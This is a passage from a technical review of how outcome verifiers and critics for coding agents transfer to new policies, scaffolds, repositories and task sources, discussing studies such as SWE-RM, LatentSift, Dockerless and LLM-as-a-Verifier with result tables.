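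If that is right, the stronger policies produced trajectories that didn't suit the older trained verifiers and failures that were harder for them to spot. SWE-RM's results show that the second problem can be at least partly overcome, since Max's attempts contained enough evidence for a verifier that reads them in full to recover at least 23% of the headroom.

### Two older verifiers on another new policy

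A second test is kinder to older verifiers. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, trained a coding agent from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that solves 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified in single attempts. They then had three verifiers pick from eight attempts at each task:

| Verifier | Best@8 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, 14 billion parameters | 59.4% | +4.4 |
| OpenHands, 32 billion parameters | 59.6% | +4.6 |
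| SWR-32B, their own | 68.2% | +13.2 |

With eight candidates per task, the R2E-Gym verifier turned about 10% of this policy's failures into successes. With 26 candidates, it turned 13% of failures into successes for its developers' own agent, which had a pass@1 of 34.4%. The verifier therefore kept much of its value on a new and considerably stronger policy.

This is evidence against the idea that older verifiers fail simply because the agent is stronger. DeepSWE's trained verifier, an improved version of the R2E-Gym one, added only 1.6 points with Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which is slightly weaker than Sun and colleagues' agent. Several differences could explain this. Sun and colleagues ran their agent in R2E-Gym's own scaffold, so the trajectories were in a format familiar to the R2E-Gym verifier. They also left out trajectories of more than 80,000 tokens when they trained the agent, which may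 have taught it to finish sooner. And with eight candidates instead of 32, a verifier has fewer chances to give a wrong attempt a very high score.

The results contain hints of such errors. The R2E-Gym verifier stopped improving at about five candidates, and the OpenHands verifier's success rate went up and down with three or more. Some of this movement may be sampling error, since the gains amount to only 22 or 23 tasks.

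The older verifiers may also have been given simulated test output. Sun and colleagues attribute the attempts to SWT-32B, which elsewhere in their paper is the name of a model that simulates program output. If that model supplied the test output, the older verifiers evaluated the attempts using predicted results, which can be wrong.

SWR-32B's 68.2% can't be fairly compared with the other two results because its prompt contains the official fix, the hidden tests and an analysis of the bug based on both. The model predicts which of the tests an attempt would pass, and the system averages three such predictions for each attempt. For the Django username issue, the prompt would include the maintainers' change, so the model could compare an attempt with a fix that wouldn't be available if the issue were still open.

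Even with this help, SWR-32B classifies only 75.4% of attempts correctly. Sun and colleagues attribute its lead to reasoning about the tests before giving a verdict, whereas the older verifiers answer in a single token. Reasoning does seem to help when the inputs are the same, since it raised SWR's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% in an experiment with 4,000 training examples. But their comparison with the OpenHands verifier can't show how much of the 8.6-point lead comes from reasoning and how much from seeing the answer.

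SWR-32B's training data came from two models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, and it was tested on a different policy. But that policy was hardly independent of SWR. Sun and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate attempts by the same two models, keeping only attempts that SWR had approved. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with SWR's verdicts as the reward. The policy is therefore a poor test of how SWR would rank attempts by an unrelated policy.

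### Choosing among attempts by different models

So far, each pool of candidates has come from a single policy. Developers may also want to run several models on the same issue and submit the best patch. The verifier's scores must then be comparable across models whose attempts differ in style and success rate.

A verifier can rank each model's own attempts perfectly and still be no help in choosing between attempts from different models. Suppose it gives model A's successes 0.7 and its failures 0.5, while model B's successes get 0.9 and its failures 0.8. If the pool has one attempt from each, the verifier always picks B's, even when only A's succeeded, so it does no better than a rule that always picks model B.

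Differences in success rate can cause this kind of error even if style plays no part. Suppose a verifier's scores are calibrated for policies that succeed half the time. Model A succeeds 50% of the time and model B 75%. The two models' successes look alike, as do their failures. By the odds formula above, an attempt by B with a score of 0.5 has a 75% chance of being correct. An attempt by A with a score of 0.6 ranks higher, though its chance is only 60%. This miscalibration changes the ranking in a mixed pool but not among one model's attempts.

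Developers can fix this error by correcting each model's scores separately, since they know which model produced each attempt. They also need to correct any bias towards one model's style, and adjusting for a change in success rate alone won't do that.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested selection from a mixed pool in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Their verifier is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that they prompted but did not train. It reads two attempts at the same task and rates each on a 20-point scale. The method averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of taking the most probable one. It repeats this eight times for each of three questions: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of errors. The method then selects the attempt that does best in these comparisons.

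The averaging matters because good attempts often get the same rating. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, single ratings produced ties in 26.7% of comparisons, and averaged ratings produced none. With all three questions, the verifier ranked the success above the failure in 78.3% of pairs. Both attempts in a pair were at the same task, so this figure, unlike a pooled AUC, is directly relevant to selection.

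For SWE-bench Verified, the pool contained one attempt per task from each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, all run in the mini-swe-agent scaffold. The models solved 76.1% of tasks on average, and 84.4% of tasks were solved by at least one model. The verifier's picks solved 78.2%, recovering 0.25 of the headroom between those two figures.

It is easier to judge this result in tasks. At least one model solved 422 of the 500. The different ways of choosing would have missed an available correct patch this often:

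| Way of choosing | Tasks solved | Correct patches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 381 | 41 |
| Always Claude Opus 4.5 | 384 | 38 |
| Prompted verifier | 391 | 31 |

A random draw is too easy a baseline for a mixed pool, because one can always submit the strongest model's attempt without a verifier. The verifier's picks solved seven more tasks than the strongest model's attempts, but this difference could well be chance. If the two choices led to different results on 30 tasks, for example, the difference would have a standard error of about 5.5 tasks.

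The three models also have almost equal success rates, from 75.8% to 76.8%, so a verifier could gain very little by simply recognizing the best model. But the test leaves out the harder case, in which the models' success rates are far apart and the scores need different corrections. Comparing the attempts side by side may make the scores easier to compare, but results from this pool can't show by how much.

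### Newer and stronger policies

Kwok and colleagues also applied their verifier to five attempts per task by a single frontier model. On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 83.1% and an oracle pass@5 of 92.1%, and the verifier's picks solved 86.5% of tasks. Recovered headroom was 0.38, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so this was a gain of three tasks out of a possible eight. On MedAgentBench, where agents look up and act on simulated patient records, the verifier raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

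Gemini 2.5 Flash is older than all the models it judged in these tests. Evidently, a verifier can be somewhat useful without being as capable as the policy, and an older model can still find signs of failure in attempts by models from 2026. The gains are small, though, and each was measured on few tasks.

We can't infer from this that a trained verifier would do equally well. A prompted model hasn't learned to associate the habits of particular agents with success, so it avoids one source of error that a trained verifier has when it scores a new policy. The strongest model on which Shum and colleagues compared trained verifiers was Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while all three models in the mixed pool solve more than 75%. If wrong patches keep becoming more similar to correct ones as policies improve, the results on Qwen3-Coder-Max may overestimate how well trained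 verifiers would rank patches from those three models.

### Critics that advise the agent

Some models, called critics, read an unfinished attempt and advise the agent. They face a similar change of policy but don't have to rank anything. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (*Steer, Don't Solve*, 2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters. After every five or ten steps, the critic checks the attempt for twelve kinds of error, such as repeating a command that keeps failing. It then gives general guidance in a few sentences, without writing code or commands. If an agent had fixed only one of Django's username validators, useful advice might be to look for other places with the same check.

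Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the critiques for the first stage of training. In the second stage, the small critic wrote ten critiques at each point, and Opus chose the best and the worst. Training then made the critic more likely to write critiques like the best one. The critiqued attempts came from two policies, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

Gandhi and colleagues used one trained critic with six unmodified agents. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised success rates by 5.6 to 16.0 points, and all six gains were statistically significant. GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, and GPT-OSS-120B gained 14.4 points. Only one of the six, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, had supplied training data, so the critic also helps models that it wasn't trained on. The other test conditions were closer to those in training. All six agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, and the training tasks came from the same repositories as the benchmark,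 although the issues were different.

This is stronger evidence of transfer across policies than most verifiers have, but it concerns a different skill. An outcome verifier has to decide which of several finished patches is correct. A critic changes the attempt itself, so it can be useful without being able to recognize a correct patch. For example, advice to stop repeating a failed command is good for almost any agent. A critic's errors may also do less damage, since the agent can ignore a bad suggestion and continue.

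A critic may help just by reminding the agent to finish. Gandhi and colleagues give each agent 150 steps and add a reminder to submit after 100. With an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, the share of attempts that Qwen3-32B submitted rose from 74.8% to 90.0%, but its success rate rose only from 8.8% to 10.2%. After the first stage of training, the critic raised the success rate to 11.4%, while the submission rate was 74.6%, about the same as without a critic. For this agent at least, the extra benefit of training didn't come from more submissions.

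Testing whether such a critic could also rank would require comparing its judgements with the test results on a fixed set of finished attempts by an unfamiliar policy. Each critique already includes a verdict on whether the agent is on track, which could be used for this comparison. A higher success rate after advice doesn't measure how accurate those verdicts are.

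## Does a change of scaffold break a verifier?

Shum and colleagues ran all three of their policies in OpenHands, so the logs given to the verifiers always had the same tools and layout. A new scaffold changes that layout and also affects what the policy does. In the closest test so far, matching a verifier to its agent did not clearly help, but the policy changed along with the scaffold, so the test does not isolate the scaffold's effect.

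### One edit in two formats

Suppose an agent corrects the first of Django's two username validators, which means changing line 10 of one file. In a scaffold with an editing tool, the policy might write:

```
{"tool": "replace_line",
 "path": "django/contrib/auth/validators.py",
 "line": 10,
 "text": "    regex = r'^[\\w.@+-]+\\Z'"}
```

In a scaffold that offers only a shell, it might write:

```
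sed -i '10s/+\$/+\\Z/' django/contrib/auth/validators.py
```

Both calls produce the same patch, but the verifier reads different text. The first call contains the whole new line, with its backslashes doubled because the format requires it. The second contains only the characters that change, so a reader has to work out the new line from the old one. An editing tool also typically returns the lines around the edit, whereas this shell command prints nothing. A verifier that has only seen edits followed by the new code may treat the empty reply as a bad sign.

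The scaffold also affects how much of its reasoning a policy writes down. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, many of the best models return only the tool call, with no explanation, in the default version of SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold. Its developers changed the scaffold to require a short summary at every turn. The same policy can therefore produce logs with or without the passages that the R2E-Gym verifier seems to rely on.

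System prompts and step limits affect how the agent attempts the task. A prompt may tell the agent to reproduce the bug first, or to write a plan before editing the code. In the *Agentic Rubrics* experiments, one policy had 30 turns and the other 50, with a reminder every five turns of how many were left. With a tight limit, many failures end in a half-finished edit, which is easy to spot, while with a looser limit the same policy may finish the edit but get it wrong. Scaffolds also shorten long outputs, and if one keeps only the beginning and end of a test run's output, the log may omit the name of the failing test.

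### What a common format can't fix

Developers can convert all logs to one format before training and scoring. A converter can rename tools, put their arguments in a fixed order and drop the system prompt, which would remove most of the difference between the two calls above. But it can't restore output that the scaffold cut or explanations that the policy never wrote. It also doesn't change the agent's behaviour, including how many steps it takes and the order in which it searches, edits and tests.

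Shell commands are especially awkward to convert, because one command can search for a file, edit it and run the tests, while a scaffold with separate tools records three steps. A converter could replay the commands to recover the edited lines, but the log would then contain text that the policy never received. A verifier might mark an attempt down for not responding to an error message that only the converter had produced.

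### Policies learn the habits of their scaffold

Policies depend heavily on the scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, put the same models into four scaffolds and measured pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands and OpenCode are open-source, Claude Code is Anthropic's own, and mini-swe-agent has about 100 lines of code and offers only a shell. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase. Here are two models before and after fine-tuning on coding trajectories (three of the four OpenHands figures come from other reports):

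| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| after SWE-Lego fine-tuning | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| after Nebius fine-tuning | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The fine-tuned models' success rates vary more between scaffolds, in percentage points, than those of the models they started from. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model the conventions of one scaffold. The relative changes support this less clearly. When moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its successes before fine-tuning and 29% after it.

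*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* found a similar pattern on office-style tasks.

In this 2026 paper, a model trained on Claude Code trajectories scored 24.2 on a benchmark run in Claude Code, while a model trained on trajectories from another scaffold, OpenClaw, scored 16.1. On a second benchmark, run in OpenClaw, the OpenClaw-trained model led by 6.2 points. The benchmark changed along with the scaffold, so the reversal may not be due to the scaffold alone.

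A verifier is usually a fine-tuned model too, and Thangarajah and colleagues note that most public trajectory collections come from OpenHands, so it may pick up the same habits. But a verifier only has to read tool calls, so it can't fail the way SWE-Lego did. SWE-Lego scored 8.4%, the lowest of the fine-tuned models in the table, because OpenCode couldn't parse its calls.

A new scaffold can also make a verifier miscalibrated just by changing the success rate. The Nebius model's success rate falls from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent. By the odds formula above, a score of 0.5 that was calibrated in OpenHands should become 0.21 in mini-swe-agent, even if the ranking of the attempts stays the same.

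### Swapping verifiers between agents

Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, tested several verifiers on three agents. For each agent, every verifier started from the same 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. The selection had four stages. The verifier scored all the attempts and kept the better half, existing tests and then model-written tests removed more, and the verifier's original scores decided among the rest. The table gives Best@16:

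| Verifier in the first stage | DeepSWE agent | R2E-Gym agent | CWM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 59.26% | 49.70% | 54.21% |
| R2E-Gym | 57.95% | 46.56% | 53.51% |
| Matching-pairs | 58.75% | 48.38% | 53.11% |
| AgentPRM | 59.76% | 46.56% | 53.31% |
| LatentSift | 60.06% | 47.73% | 54.21% |

The matching-pairs verifier was trained on pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. Han and colleagues developed LatentSift themselves and adapted AgentPRM, a method for web agents, to code.

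DeepSWE's verifier beat R2E-Gym's verifier by 3.1 points on the R2E-Gym agent and by 1.3 points on the DeepSWE agent. If familiarity with the agent were decisive, DeepSWE's verifier should have had a larger lead on its own agent.

The four results give a rough estimate of the advantage of a matched verifier, which is 1.3 points on the DeepSWE agent and −3.1 on the R2E-Gym agent, or −0.9 on average. Averaging cancels out any general difference in quality between the two verifiers, if that difference is about the same number of points on both agents. There may be such a difference, because DeepSWE's verifier has a newer base model (Qwen3-14B instead of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B). If there are 50 tasks per agent on which only one of the two verifiers succeeds, the standard error of the average is about 1 point. The data would then be compatible with a matched verifier having an advantage of about 1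 point, but not 3 or 4.

This is weaker evidence about scaffolds than it looks, because the agents differ in policy as well as scaffold. The DeepSWE and R2E-Gym scaffolds also share a software framework and an editing interface, and differ mainly in their prompts, tool protocol and settings. A verifier that works across these two scaffolds might still fail on logs made up of shell commands.

Trajectories did get much longer. The R2E-Gym verifier processed about 23,000 tokens per attempt on the R2E-Gym agent and about 48,000 on the DeepSWE agent, well above the 32,000-token window it was trained with. It still finished only 1.3 points behind.

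The loss may have been larger without the tests. On the DeepSWE agent, the first stage kept a correct attempt on 97.4% of the tasks that had one. Keeping eight attempts at random would have done so on 93.2%, so a bad verifier could do little harm at this stage. On the R2E-Gym agent, Han and colleagues also kept the eight attempts with the fewest steps, without changing the later stages. This reached 47.60%, slightly more than using the agent's own verifier in the first stage. Best@16 without any tests would be a much better measure of how well each verifier transfers.

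The CWM column compares training recipes rather than measuring how well the released verifiers transfer. CWM is an open model from Meta that came without a verifier, so Han and colleagues retrained all four verifiers on another base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

### Using the policy's own hidden states

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it processes. LatentSift saves these states while the policy works and compares them with states from earlier attempts whose outcomes are known, so a second model doesn't have to read every attempt.

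It first averages the states within each step, separately for the policy's reasoning, its tool calls and the environment's outputs. For each average, it finds the nearest state of the same kind in a bank of successful attempts and in a bank of failed ones, and calculates

margin = distance to nearest failure − distance to nearest success

A positive margin means the step looks more like part of a success. LatentSift then averages the margins over the attempt, with more weight on later steps. The weights are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so margins of −1, 0 and 2 in a three-step attempt give (0 × −1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 1.33.

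Next, LatentSift ranks the attempts at each task from 0 to 1 on reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and takes each attempt's lowest rank. An attempt with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.2, so an attempt must rank well on all three to score well. LatentSift averages this lowest rank with the rank from a small trained scorer that also uses hidden states, and keeps the top half of the attempts. A conventional verifier then makes the final choice from those.

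The method needs access to the policy's internals, which developers usually don't have when they use a model through an API. It also needs a new bank for each policy, because hidden states from different models have no common scale or coordinates. Han and colleagues built each agent's bank from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed trajectories, taken from repositories outside the benchmark. A new scaffold around the same policy might also require a new bank, since each hidden state depends on all the text before it, including the system prompt. Han and colleagues didn't test a bank built with one scaffold on another.

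LatentSift therefore avoids the problem of transfer by collecting labelled attempts for every agent. Its gains over each agent's usual verifier were 0.8, 1.2 and 0 points, small enough to be due to chance. The 49% to 62% reduction in tokens used for verification is more convincing.

### Judging the patch alone

A verifier can also read only the issue and the patch, without the log. The two calls in the Django example then look identical, and the length of the trajectory no longer matters. The scaffold still has some influence through the patch that the policy writes. A step limit can leave an edit unfinished, and test scripts that the agent did not delete may end up in the patch.

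Leaving out the trajectory removes evidence that the verifier could use. The log shows which code the agent read before making the change and, if the agent ran Django's authentication tests, whether they passed. When Jain and colleagues left out the trajectory, recovered headroom fell from 0.28 to 0.11, but they measured this on a familiar agent.

All the methods in *Agentic Rubrics* leave out the trajectory to keep the agent's thoughts from swaying the scores, so the paper can't show whether the loss is smaller on an unfamiliar scaffold. Its results do show that selection from the patch can work much better than Jain and colleagues' figure suggests. Reading only the issue and the patch, with 16 attempts per task, GPT-5 recovered 0.50 of the headroom for Qwen3-32B and 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. But GPT-5 is a far stronger reader than a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, so we can't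 tell from the gap which input is better.

A verifier can also gather its own evidence. In the main *Agentic Rubrics* method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist for the issue, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks which items a patch satisfies, and the score is the weighted share of items satisfied. This raised recovered headroom to 0.63 and 0.56. When Claude wrote the checklist without seeing the repository, Best@16 fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points.

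The checklist partly replaces what the agent's log would have shown about the code, and it is the same for every candidate, whichever scaffold produced it, so it is promising for unfamiliar scaffolds. But both policies ran in SWE-agent, so the experiment doesn't show that the method transfers to other scaffolds.

### A prompted verifier in other scaffolds

Kwok and colleagues tried their prompted verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two more scaffolds on Terminal-Bench V2. In Terminus-Kira, its picks from five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79.4% of tasks, compared with an official single-attempt score of 74.7%, a difference of about four tasks.

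In Terminus-2, the verifier's picks from attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex solved 71.2% of tasks. Kwok and colleagues compare this with single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with single attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex, so we can't tell how much the verifier added. A more informative test, also in Terminus-2, used 20 attempts per task. Pass@1 was 52.6%, and when the verifier compared every pair of attempts, its picks solved 67.4%.

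Kwok and colleagues infer that the verifier judges the terminal's state and progress on the task, not the surface patterns of a scaffold. That is plausible for a model that was not trained on scored trajectories from one scaffold. But they paired each scaffold with a different policy, so the results can't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the policy.

### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that keeps the policy fixed, changes only the scaffold, and scores both sets of attempts with the same trained verifier. Han and colleagues kept the R2E-Gym scaffold fixed and changed the policy, using policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

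Such an experiment could use Thangarajah and colleagues' software, which passes requests between an unmodified scaffold and whichever model the experimenter chooses. In their results, Qwen3-30B-A3B succeeds on 25.2% of tasks in OpenHands, 26.8% in Claude Code and 27.6% in OpenCode. It seems a suitable policy because these rates are so close that a change in ranking would be hard to attribute to a change in the success rate.

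The part that takes the least compute needs no new agent runs. An experimenter could take finished OpenHands trajectories, rewrite their tool calls and replies in another scaffold's format, and score them again. The patches, their labels and the agent's decisions would stay the same, so any change in Best@K would come from the format.

The next step would be to run the policy in the second scaffold and score its attempts with two verifiers of the same design, one trained on each scaffold. The difference in their performance would measure the effect of an unfamiliar scaffold, including differences in the agent's behaviour. A patch-only verifier should also score the attempts from both scaffolds. If it also did worse in the second scaffold, the patches there would probably be harder to judge.

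All these comparisons should leave out tests and report pass@1, Best@K and oracle pass@K for each scaffold. If two verifiers have different outcomes on 50 of 500 tasks, the smallest gap distinguishable from sampling error is about 3 points. Repeating the experiment with several policies would make smaller effects detectable and show whether the drop in verifier performance on a new scaffold depends on the policy.

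## Do verifiers carry over to unseen repositories, task sources and programming languages?

Even if a developer never changes the agent, the verifier will have to score attempts on new code. A verifier trained on attempts at Django issues might next score an attempt at another Django issue, an issue from a repository outside its training data, a task from a source that creates its tasks differently, or a task in another programming language. Papers tend to call all of these unseen tasks, but these cases differ a lot in how much of the verifier's training still applies.

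A verifier trained on Django issues can use what it has learned about the project when it judges a new one, such as which files hold the validators and what the test output looks like. In a new repository, it must rely on more general signs of success. A new task source can change both the bugs and the tests that determine which attempts count as successes. SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench use issues reported on GitHub, while SWE-smith plants bugs in working code. R2E-Gym starts from old commits and has a language model write the issue descriptions.

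### Holding out issues or repositories

If researchers hold out random issues, most repositories end up in both the training and the test data. To test a verifier or an agent on new repositories, they have to keep whole repositories out of training. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which trains agents to write code that a proof checker can verify, tests them on both seen and new repositories. Five repositories are only in its training data, six are only in its test data, and the largest, a web framework with nearly half the tasks, is in both. Of the 109 code-generation tasks in the test data, 47 come from the web framework and 62 from new repositories, so one can compare results on the two groups.

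Splitting by repository doesn't make the test code entirely unfamiliar, because the verifier's base model was probably pretrained on popular repositories. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that coding agents depend heavily on familiar features of a repository. With those features removed, agents spent much more of their effort exploring the code and finding where to edit. On newer SWE-rebench tasks, the same changes did not lower pass@1. The study tested agents, but a verifier built on the same kind of model may also benefit from familiar code.

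Three of the four main studies on this question used verifiers that appeared in earlier sections. In the other, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a verifier that searches the repository before it gives a score. The studies tested different changes:

| Study | What was new in the test | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Chong | issues | task sources, agent and nearly all repositories |
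| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | programming problems and, in some tests, the kind of programs | problem collection and languages |
| Shum and colleagues, comparison of training sources | task source and probably most repositories | language (Python) |
| Zeng and colleagues | repositories and, for the older verifiers, languages | languages, for their own verifier |

### New issues from three familiar sources

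Hu and Chong trained SWE-CRITIX on tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith together, then tested it on a random 20% of the issues. Its overall accuracy of 78% hides large differences between the sources. The table compares its accuracy after reinforcement learning with that of a rule that calls every attempt a success:

| Task source | Test attempts | Accuracy of always answering "success" | Accuracy of SWE-CRITIX | Successes it accepted | Failures it rejected |
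|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 5,846 | 67.8% | 62.4% | 67.4% | 51.8% |
| SWE-rebench | 11,872 | 65.5% | 78.4% | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| SWE-smith | 25,727 | 66.1% | 81.5% | 92.2% | 60.8% |

On R2E-Gym, the trained verifier did 5.5 points worse than the rule, a gap too large to be sampling error. It rejected 975 failures but also 1,294 successes.

Accuracy depends on the verifier's threshold for answering yes, so it can be low even when the ranking is useful. For a verifier that only answers yes or no, the AUC is the average of the last two columns, because ties count half. This gives 0.60 for R2E-Gym, 0.78 for SWE-rebench and 0.76 for SWE-smith. SWE-CRITIX is therefore slightly better than chance on R2E-Gym. It separates successes from failures about equally well on the other two sources, even though its accuracy is higher on SWE-smith. These AUCs are pooled, so they are only weak evidence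 about selection.

Hu and Chong suggest that the verifier may do poorly on R2E-Gym because that source supplied less training data. That can't be the whole explanation if the training data had roughly the same mix of sources as the test data, because SWE-rebench would then have supplied less than half as much as SWE-smith. Unfamiliar repositories are an even less likely cause. The published R2E-Gym verifier was trained on only 10 repositories, so SWE-CRITIX was probably trained on many attempts in each of them.

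The cause may be in the tasks themselves. If a model-written description leaves out something that the tests check, a patch can fail for a reason that neither the issue nor the trajectory reveals. Or wrong patches for R2E-Gym tasks may come closer to working. Hu and Chong's results don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show how SWE-CRITIX would do on a new source, since all three sources were in its training data. A simple test would be to train it on two sources and evaluate it on the third.

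### New problems and closer wrong answers

Venkatkrishna and colleagues controlled the quality of wrong answers directly in their tests with lists of short programs. They started from 4,903 competitive programming problems with reliable tests and had language models write solutions in Python, C++ and Java. They then trained verifiers of three sizes on 50,000 lists and measured how often each picked the correct program for problems that weren't in the training data:

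| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of programs as in training | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Programs by stronger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70–90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Misleading presentation | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |

Random guessing would get about 32%. The largest verifier could handle new problems when nothing else changed. At every verifier size, near-misses hurt performance more than stronger program writers did. If some task sources produce more near-misses than others, a verifier's accuracy could vary between them, as SWE-CRITIX's does, even if the code is equally familiar.

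Venkatkrishna and colleagues also looked at which parts of the training mattered. In the full method, the verifier reasons at length before answering, learns from judgements that it generates during training, and learns from its wrong judgements as well as its right ones. They call the second feature on-policy training, but it concerns the verifier's own judgements, not whether the programs come from the model that it will later assess. The table gives average accuracy over the four tests when they took away one feature at a time:

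| Training method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Short reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Judgements collected in advance | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Right judgements only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

The smallest verifier lost the most without fresh judgements, and the two larger ones without long reasoning. About two thirds of the largest verifier's 26-point loss in the second row comes from cutting its limit from 16,384 to 4,096 tokens, and the rest from starting with a model that hadn't already learned to write long reasoning. On near-misses, only shortening the reasoning made much difference to the largest verifier. Its score fell from 66.8% with the full method to 44.2% with short reasoning, but was 67.6% with judgements collected in advance and 65.2% with right judgements only.

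This is a good reason to try longer reasoning in trajectory verifiers, but weak evidence that those verifiers would carry over to new repositories. A competition program is self-contained, whereas a patch can be wrong because of code in another file. The training and test problems also come from the same collection.

### Training on one source and testing on another

Shum and colleagues tested a change of task source by training separate verifiers on SWE-rebench, SWE-smith, SWE-Gym and combinations of these, then having each verifier pick from 32 attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified. Single attempts succeed 51.6% of the time with Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 67.0% with Qwen3-Coder-Max.

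| Training source | Best@32, Flash | Best@32, Max | ECE, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 61.2% | 71.8% | 0.076 |
| SWE-smith | 58.4% | 70.0% | 0.033 |
| SWE-Gym | 58.8% | 71.4% | 0.087 |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-smith | 60.2% | 72.0% | 0.034 |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench | 61.0% | 71.2% | 0.087 |
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 59.6% | 71.4% | 0.138 |
| All three | 61.2% | 71.8% | 0.067 |

Every verifier did better than a random draw. Even the one trained only on SWE-smith's planted bugs gained 6.8 points on Flash, or 34 tasks, when it judged fixes for issues that people had reported. Its 3.0-point gain on Max is small enough to be chance. Still, a verifier can evidently be useful on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on.

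Shum and colleagues' suggestion that SWE-rebench is the best source is less clearly supported. On Flash, SWE-rebench leads SWE-smith by 2.8 points, or 14 tasks. That is about two standard errors if the two verifiers' results differ on 50 tasks, but it is also the largest of the three gaps between single sources, and picking the largest makes a chance result more likely. SWE-rebench leads SWE-Gym by 12 tasks on Flash but only 2 on Max. It comes first among the single sources on both policies, so I would choose it if I could have only one, but not with much confidence.

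Mixing sources made little difference to selection. SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym together did exactly as well as SWE-rebench alone. Shum and colleagues say that adding SWE-smith and SWE-Gym improves calibration, and the full mixture is slightly better calibrated. But more variety doesn't reliably help calibration, since on Flash, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith together have an ECE of 0.138, higher than either source alone.

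### Do more repositories help?

SWE-RM was trained on about 170 repositories, while the earlier published verifiers were trained on only 10 or 11. This greater variety may explain its better results.

Shum and colleagues' comparison of training sources suggests that variety isn't the main reason. SWE-Gym has 11 repositories, yet their verifier trained on it alone gained 7.2 points on Flash and 4.4 on Max, more than half of SWE-RM's gain on each policy. The rest of SWE-RM's gain may come from its additional repositories or from its much larger number of training trajectories.

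An experimenter could isolate the effect of repository variety by keeping the number of training trajectories fixed and spreading them over 10, 50 or 150 repositories. Hu and Chong's collection covers 1,655 repositories, which is enough to do this and hold out several hundred for testing.

### Searching the repository without running it

A verifier could also search an unfamiliar repository for relevant information. Given an issue, the official fix and a candidate patch, Dockerless first writes two to four questions intended to help distinguish a correct patch from an incomplete one. For each question, a sub-agent searches the repository with read-only shell commands such as `find` and `grep` and returns a short answer with the relevant code. The verifier then reads the answers and the patches and outputs 1 or 0. As with SWE-RM, the score comes from the relative probabilities of the two outputs.

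For the Django username issue, one question might be which classes check usernames. A search for the old regular expression would find both validators, so the verifier could reject a patch that changes only one. Dockerless never runs the project's code, so nobody has to install the project's dependencies or get its tests working.

To train it, Zeng and colleagues had GLM-5, a large general-purpose model, follow this procedure for patches with known test results. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, only on the runs whose verdicts agreed with the tests. The runs covered 3,700 issues from SWE-Gym, which is all Python, and Multi-SWE-RL, which includes several languages.

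Zeng and colleagues tested the Dockerless verifier on 500 attempts from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which has tasks in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Rust and TypeScript. Half the attempts in each set succeeded. They state that the training and test datasets are disjoint. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026), which used Multi-SWE-RL to train an agent, found that the 69 repositories in its training sample don't overlap with either benchmark. The Dockerless evaluation therefore probably covers new repositories but not new languages.

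| Verifier | AUC, SWE-bench Verified | AUC, Multi-SWE-bench Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 0.721 | −0.089 |
| DeepSWE | 0.667 | 0.629 | −0.038 |
| R2E-Gym | 0.643 | 0.551 | −0.092 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.610 | 0.537 | −0.073 |
| OpenHands | 0.486 | 0.522 | +0.036 |
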